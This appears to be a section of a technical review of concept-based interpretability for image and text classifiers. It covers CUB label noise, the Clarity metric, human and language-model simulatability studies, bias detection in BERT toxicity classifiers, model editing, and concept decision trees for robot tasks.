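CUB has real photographs with labeled attributes, but the labels are a weak standard to test concepts against. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) found that each photograph's labels, which came from a single crowdworker, agreed with the species-wide majority vote on only about 82% of image-attribute pairs. Agreement was about 84% among the labels the worker was most certain of.

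Concept models trained on the species-wide labels matched about 95% of them. A model could match all of them by recognising the species and outputting its usual attributes, without detecting those attributes in the photograph. Part of the gap between 82% and 95% must reflect workers' mistakes, but much of it probably comes from this shortcut. Classifiers that received only the recorded attributes of each photograph identified at most 37.5% of the birds, while an ordinary concept bottleneck reached 72.6%. Graded scores can hold real visual evidence that yes-or-no labels miss, so 37.5% is only a reference point, and a model could exceed it without using the shortcut.

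Saralajew and colleagues then tested a concept embedding model, which gives each concept a vector as well as a score, by blurring the body part that each concept names. Blurring that part lowered the concept's score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely more than blurring a random spot did. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases, so the model was using the blurred region, although its concept scores hardly reflected this.

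Saralajew and colleagues built a version of the model that computes each concept score from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, but the highest-scoring patch was often not near the part named by the concept. With species-wide labels, it was near the named part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts, because the head identifies the species best and so also predicts the species' other attributes. With per-photograph labels, the figures were 59% and 46%.

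*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) removes the shortcut by making the species an unreliable guide to a bird's attributes. It uses 38,400 generated images of 33 species with one attribute changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. Given that image, a concept model predicted exactly the attributes of a normal blue jay, including a blue crown. Several concept models, trained on either kind of label, and several vision-language models could not reliably detect the changed attributes. Because image generators make mistakes, Bader and colleagues kept only the tenth of the images for each combination that a question-answering model rated best, and had people check samples.

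### The Clarity score

Panousis and Marcos combine concept correctness with two other demands in a single number. Sparsity $S$ is the share of concepts that a model leaves unused for an image. Precision $P$ is the share of the used concepts that human labels mark as present. Accuracy $A$ is the share of correct class predictions. Clarity is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{Clarity}=\frac{3}{\dfrac1S+\dfrac1P+\dfrac1A}.$$

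The harmonic mean stays close to the lowest of the three values, so a high value on one cannot make up for a very low value on another. For each dataset, the table compares the model with the highest Clarity to the most accurate CLIP-based model. SUN here is a set of 14,340 scene photographs with 102 attributes.

| Dataset | Concept scores | Accuracy | Sparsity | Precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
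| CUB | From a layer trained on attribute labels | 77.5% | 0.966 | 0.538 | 0.72 |
| CUB | From CLIP | 83.2% | 0.837 | 0.153 | 0.33 |
| SUN | From a layer trained on attribute labels | 56.4% | 0.874 | 0.345 | 0.51 |
| SUN | From CLIP | 65.1% | 0.557 | 0.104 | 0.23 |

The harmonic mean for the first row is 3/(1/0.966 + 1/0.538 + 1/0.775) = 3/(1.035 + 1.859 + 1.290) = 3/4.184 = 0.72. An ordinary average would give 0.76 for the first row and 0.61 for the second, making the CLIP-based model look far better than it is. Of CUB's 312 attributes, the first model uses about 11 per photograph and gets about 6 right, while the CLIP-based model uses about 51 and gets about 8 right.

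Even that overstates what CLIP adds. An ordinary concept model that used nearly every attribute had a precision of 0.106, which is roughly the share of attributes present in an average photograph. Choosing attributes at random would therefore give a precision of about 0.11, compared with 0.153 for the CLIP-based model. A post-hoc CBM fitted to the CUB attributes scored 0.109.

Plain concept accuracy is a bad measure here because a model that called every attribute absent would be right about 89% of the time. With one of the gates that Panousis and Marcos compared, CLIP's scores and the trained layer's had similar concept accuracy, 88.2% and 89.6%, but their precision was 0.175 and 0.474.

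Precision can penalize models without gates, such as the post-hoc CBM, for correct reasoning. For these models, a concept counts as used if its absolute contribution to the predicted class exceeds a cutoff, so if a model correctly treats the absence of a red crest as evidence for a species, "red crest" counts as a wrong concept.

Clarity weights accuracy, sparsity and precision equally, and changing the weights can change which model scores higher. An ordinary concept model without gates had an accuracy of 0.617, a sparsity of 0.936 and a precision of 0.653. Panousis and Marcos list its Clarity as 0.63, but that is the harmonic mean of precision and accuracy alone. With all three terms it is 0.71, almost level with the best model's 0.72. Doubling the weight of precision puts the ordinary model ahead, by 0.70 to 0.66. An auditor might well prefer it, since about two thirds of the concepts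 it uses are right, compared with about half for the other model. Panousis and Marcos report that Clarity was still linked to people's trust under other weights, but this does not settle which weights suit a given use.

Sparsity also depends on the size of the concept bank, so a high value can still leave hundreds of concepts to read, as it did for the gated model on ImageNet. Clarity doesn't measure fidelity either, so a poor explanation of the black-box model can score well.

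### When the labels are wrong or missing

All these tests except the divergence estimate need concept labels. Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed the ten datasets used most often in 123 papers on concept models since 2020. Each had at least one of four faults: noisy labels, missing labels, subjective concepts, or no practical reason to correct a concept. CUB, which 72 of the papers used, had all four.

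Bad labels can make a sound model look wrong. *Hide and Seek* (2026) searched for Broden concepts that an image encoder could not recognise, inspected the worst cases by hand, and found that the labels were at fault. It dropped 27 of 170 concepts, including "beak", "eye" and "clock". Clarity's precision on CUB has the same weakness. It relies on one crowdworker's judgment per photograph, so even a perfect concept model would score below 1.

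Where no labels exist, a multimodal model can judge whether a named concept appears in an image. *CFM* (2026) asks GPT-5-mini about each of the ten concept names that a method ranks highest for a photograph, one at a time. As a control, it also asks about random names from the same method's vocabulary, so that a method gains no advantage from a vocabulary full of common objects. GPT-5-mini judged CFM's top-ranked names to be present more often than the random ones, by 42.8 percentage points.

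Such a judge makes mistakes, as GPT-4.1's disagreements with CUB's crowdworkers suggest, and it may share some of them with the model that supplied the training labels. Checking only the top names also misses the opposite error, a low score for a plainly visible concept. A developer can estimate both kinds of error by having people label a random sample of images for each concept, including images with low scores.

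## What people can do with sparse concept explanations

A short list of correctly named concepts is useful only if it lets people do something they could not do without it. The usual test is simulatability, or how well someone who has studied an explanation can predict the model's output on new inputs.

### Predicting the model's choice

Wong and colleagues ran such a test in 2021 on a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes to its images. They chose this network because synthetic pictures of its features are easier to interpret than those of an ordinary ResNet-50. Its sparse layer used about 39 features per class.

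For each of 100 ImageNet classes, annotators saw five features that the decision layer used for the class, but did not know what the class was. Each feature appeared as a synthetic image that strongly activates it, along with its weight. The annotators chose which of three photographs best matched the features. The correct answer was the photograph the model gave the highest probability for that class. Each layer had 1,000 tasks, and random guessing would be correct 33.3% of the time.

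| Tasks | Dense layer | Sparse layer |
|---|---|---|
| All | 35.6% | 63.0% |
| Right photograph shows the class | 44.0% | 72.2% |
| Right photograph shows another class | 30.6% | 57.3% |

The last row is the most informative. Annotators who had seen the sparse layer's features picked the photograph the model scored highest more than half the time, even when it showed something else, so they were doing more than recognising the object.

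In each condition, annotators predicted the choices of the layer whose features they had seen. The result therefore shows that the sparse replacement is easier to predict than the original, but not that its features help people predict the original. Fel and colleagues tested people's predictions of the original network in their CRAFT experiment, with mixed results.

Experts may be able to learn concepts from a model. De Santis and colleagues cite a 2025 study that extracted concepts from the chess engine AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

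### How many concepts a person can use

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested explanations of different lengths on 125 people recruited online, most with little knowledge of machine learning. The explanations were sparse weighted sums of labelled objects, fitted to a scene classifier's predictions. For each of ten photographs, participants ticked the concepts they could see, and the interface used the ticks to calculate scores for four classes. A fourth group saw ten example images for each class instead of concepts.

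| Explanation | Present concepts that people ticked | Model's class identified | Median time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example images | | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

Guessing among four classes gives 25% accuracy. For the concept groups, the third column uses the class that scored highest based on the concepts the participant ticked. The study included only photographs for which correct ticks would lead to the model's class, so every error in those groups came from a wrong or missing tick. Longer lists made people less thorough, and they spent about 2.2 seconds per concept with 8 concepts and 1.4 seconds with 32.

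Concepts had no clear advantage over example images. Individual results varied widely, with standard deviations of 22 to 30 points. If the four groups were about equal in size, the 4.8-point gap between the 8-concept group and the example-image group is smaller than its standard error of about 7 points.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend fewer than 32 concepts. This limit is based on participants' preferences and on the smaller share of concepts they recognised in longer explanations, but they identified the model's class about equally well with 8, 16 and 32 concepts. When participants could see how many of the model's predictions each length reproduced, 28% preferred 8 concepts, 33% preferred 16, 21% preferred 32 and 6% preferred 64. A developer looking for a fault might accept a longer list. With five concepts per class, comparing two classes means reading at most ten, well within the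 limit.

The first column also matters for correcting a concept model by hand. In the x-ray experiment of Koh and colleagues, corrections reduced the error because they used the recorded labels. People who overlook three of every ten visible concepts would sometimes replace a correct score with a wrong one.

### Trust and being right

Panousis and Marcos tested whether their Clarity score, which combines sparsity, concept precision and accuracy, matches people's trust in a model. For each of 100 CUB photographs, they listed the active concepts and their contributions for each model, which gave 800 lists. Fifty participants each saw 30 lists and judged, from the concepts alone, whether the model had classified the bird correctly. Ratings ran from −2 ("almost sure it's wrong") to 2 ("almost sure it's right"), and a model's trust score is its average rating.

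Trust correlated with Clarity at $r = 0.97$. The correlation was 0.94 for precision alone, 0.63 for sparsity and −0.47 for accuracy, though the last two could be due to chance. But with 800 lists for 100 photographs, the study covered only eight models, so each correlation is based on eight data points. Models with a concept layer trained on attribute labels had an average trust score of 0.79, while those that used CLIP's scores averaged −0.03. Any measure that separates these two groups will correlate strongly with trust, so the study cannot show that Clarity is a better guide than precision.

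People can also trust a model's explanations when the model is wrong. Suppose two models each classify 80 of 100 birds correctly. Participants rate every list of concepts from model A as 1. They rate model B's lists as 1 when the model is right and −2 when it is wrong. Model A gets an average trust score of 1 and model B only 0.4, yet only B's explanations let people catch mistakes. Panousis and Marcos report average ratings, which don't show whether people trusted a model less when it was wrong. If the negative correlation between trust and accuracy is real, people tended to trust the more accurate models less.

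### Language models in place of people

Studies with people are expensive, so some researchers use a language model as the participant. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini a description of a text classification task and a list of the most important concepts for each class, with each concept shown as the few words that activate it most. In some versions, GPT-4o-mini also saw example texts with the classifier's predictions. It then predicted the classifier's output on new texts. This test concerns the black-box model, because the concepts came from the classifier's own features and the target was its own output.

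Concepts from NMF ranked first across 24,560 settings. Sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions, tied for second. Concepts from PCA and a closely related method ranked below having no explanation. NMF also ranked first with two other language models. The 24,560 settings cost about seven dollars in total.

However, explanations helped GPT-4o-mini only when the class names were hidden, for example by replacing "surgeon" with "Class_0". With the real names visible, it could apparently classify the texts without explanations. *ConSim* also acknowledges that there is no proof that people would rank the methods in the same order, and relies on earlier evidence that language models and people tend to agree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes a similar assumption for explanations that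 highlight input words.

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer language models and found problems both with and without class names. The classifier had misclassified half of their test texts, so a simulator that always gave the true label would score 50%. Yet simulators that saw only the task description and the class names scored above 70% on several datasets. To reach 70%, a simulator must reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. It can do this without any explanation if the same texts are hard for it to classify.

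Adding explanations changed the scores only slightly. One method for distinguishing dentists, physicians and surgeons described "dentist" with words such as "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor", while another used "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth". Both scored 71.2%. The gains were clearest for classes that were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.

Hiding the class names created a different shortcut, because an explanation could score well just by revealing them. Poché and colleagues added a baseline that used the classes themselves as concepts, so it explained "Class_0" as "surgeon". It beat every real method, although it contains no information about how the classifier decides. The same flaw could raise the score of any concept method whose words reveal the class, including the more readable ones that *ConSim* ranked highest. The team recommends including this baseline in future tests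 and using more texts that the classifier gets wrong. Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger models might make better use of explanations.

### Finding a bias in a toxicity classifier

The clearest practical result comes from Wong and colleagues, who examined two toxic-comment classifiers built on the language model BERT. Toxic-BERT was known to treat mentions of identity groups as evidence of toxicity, and its developers trained a successor, Debiased-BERT, to reduce this bias.

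For each feature in a sparse decision layer, Wong and colleagues collected the words that affected it most. In Toxic-BERT, words for nationalities, religions and sexual identities made up 27% of the words for features that signal toxicity. In the dense layer's ten largest features, the share was 7.5%, so the bias was much harder to see. In Debiased-BERT, such words no longer counted towards toxicity but made up 43% of the words for features that count against it.

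To test this, Wong and colleagues took toxic sentences that the sparse version of Debiased-BERT had labelled correctly and added the word "christianity" to the end. The sparse version then classified 74.4% of the edited sentences as non-toxic, compared with 62.2% for the original Debiased-BERT, which has a dense layer.

The sparse layer only suggested the bias, and the evidence about the original classifier comes from running it on the edited sentences. That evidence is limited, partly because the sentences were chosen for the sparse version, so the 62.2% includes any that the original had already misjudged. In the three printed examples, the toxicity score started at 0.51 or 0.52 and fell by 0.03 to 0.06, so a small shift was enough to cross the 0.5 threshold. Adding a neutral word to the same sentences instead would show how much of the effect is due to "christianity" itself.

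A similar procedure for images gave weaker evidence about the original network. Annotators could describe the patterns that activate an ImageNet classifier's features in 20% more cases for the sparse layer than for the dense one. Adding one of these patterns to a photograph, such as a chain-link fence for "ballplayer", consistently changed the sparse layer's prediction but only sometimes changed the dense layer's.

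### Correcting a single decision

When a classifier's score is a sum of a few concept terms, a user can remove one term and recompute the answer. On ImageNet, setting a single feature to zero corrected more than 30% of the sparse layer's mistakes. To test whether people could understand these mistakes, Wong and colleagues showed annotators a misclassified photograph and the top feature for each of the two classes involved, without naming the classes. Annotators judged that the wrongly predicted class's feature was present in the photograph in 70.7% of cases, compared with 16.6% for a random feature. In 60.1% of cases, they thought it matched the photograph better than the true class's feature did. The mistakes were therefore often understandable, because the photograph contained the misleading pattern.

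Finding the feature to remove requires knowing the right answer, so this method can diagnose errors but not prevent them. It also diagnoses only the sparse layer's mistakes. The dense layer may make the same mistake by adding up hundreds of small contributions, in which case removing one feature would change little.

Wong and colleagues measured this difference by swapping words in sentences that the model classified as positive. They picked a feature that one of the words activated and replaced the word with one that pushes the same feature the other way, such as "likable" with "irritating". This reversed the sparse layer's prediction 73.1% of the time and the dense layer's 52.2% of the time. The swaps also make the sentence more negative, so a good sentiment classifier should often change its answer whatever features it uses.

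Corrections can also make predictions worse if the decision layer relies on leakage, as happened with CLIP-labelled concepts in Skirzyński and colleagues' robot pictures.

### Editing the model's weights

Changing a concept's weight affects every future decision the model makes. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues deleted the concept "dog" from the class "table", they edited the post-hoc CBM and not the original classifier, which still responded to dogs. A hospital would have to deploy the edited CBM to benefit from such a change. If it kept using the original classifier, it would learn only what might need fixing.

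People can also apply an edit to the original decision layer if the concept has a direction in its feature space. They subtract the component of the class weights that lies along that direction, so that movement along it no longer changes the class's logit. Suppose a class has weights (2, 1) and "water" has the unit-length direction (0.6, 0.8). Water's weight for the class is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) gives new class weights of (0.8, −0.6).

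| Photograph | Features | Water score | Logit before | Logit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With water | (3, 4) | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Without water | (4, −3) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The edit removes water's whole contribution of 5 × 2 = 10 and leaves the other photograph's logit unchanged. But if "webbed feet" has the direction (1, 0), which overlaps with water's, the edit also reduces the weight on webbed feet from 2 to 0.8. Removing a cue that the class should not use then weakens a legitimate one. If the "water" direction represents something other than water, the edit removes that instead. After such an edit, users should rerun the classifier on photographs with and without water, and check its accuracy on the other classes.

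### Sums and decision trees

A decision tree, like a weighted sum, is a readable way to combine concepts. It applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a concept's score exceeds a threshold, and each result leads to the next test or to a decision. *ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a tree with a sparse linear model on the task of choosing a robot arm's next action, such as opening a microwave, from a camera image. Both models used the same learned concept scores from the current image and the previous step.

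In the table, completion is the share of the task the model finishes before its first wrong choice. The last two columns give the average number of questions on the tree's path to a decision and the average number of nonzero weights per action in the linear model.

| Task | Completion: tree | Completion: linear | Concepts used: tree | Concepts used: linear | Questions per decision | Weights per action |
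|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storing fruit and snacks | 94.9% | 100.0% | 5.4 | 16.0 | 3.2 | 15.7 |
| Heating bread | 84.6% | 79.7% | 5.6 | 11.0 | 3.8 | 19.0 |
| Preparing cola | 95.1% | 87.3% | 8.4 | 14.0 | 4.1 | 17.3 |
| Brewing coffee | 37.1% | 18.2% | 14.0 | 13.4 | 5.8 | 18.7 |

The tree used fewer concepts on three of the four tasks and completed more of the task on three of four. On coffee, the two used about the same number of concepts, and the tree's completion rate varied by 17 points between training runs.

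The linear model was barely sparse, which exaggerates the tree's advantage. Heating bread has 11 concepts, or 22 inputs counting the previous step, and the linear model used 19 of those inputs for an average action. Refitting it with a stronger penalty might have given a much shorter list. Wen and colleagues did try keeping only the most important concepts, and the linear model needed 7 to recover its performance on fruit and snacks and about 12 on cola. But they masked the other concepts after fitting, which is a harsher test than refitting with fewer. The two counts also measure different things, since the tree's includes only the questions on the paths it followed, while the linear model's includes all its weights, even those that contribute almost nothing to a given decision.

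Trees make it easier to locate a mistake. In one case, the bread was already in the microwave, but the score for "bread inside microwave" was 0.555, just below the tree's threshold of 0.578, so the tree's output was to open the microwave instead of closing it. Setting that score to 1 corrected the output. To find which score to change, Wen and colleagues compare the tree's path with the nearest path to the right action and look at the first question where the two paths diverge. As with zeroing a feature, this requires knowing the right action.

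The example also shows a weakness of trees. A shortfall of 0.023 reversed the decision, whereas in a weighted sum it would change the logit only in proportion to the concept's weight. A tree's path also does not show how much each concept mattered or how close the second-ranked action was to being chosen. These robot tasks have fewer than ten actions each, while a tree for ImageNet would need at least 1,000 endpoints, one for each class. Both models learned from the correct actions rather than by imitating an existing classifier, so the comparison is between two possible replacements. Wen and colleagues measured only the size of the explanations, not whether people understood the tree better than the sum.
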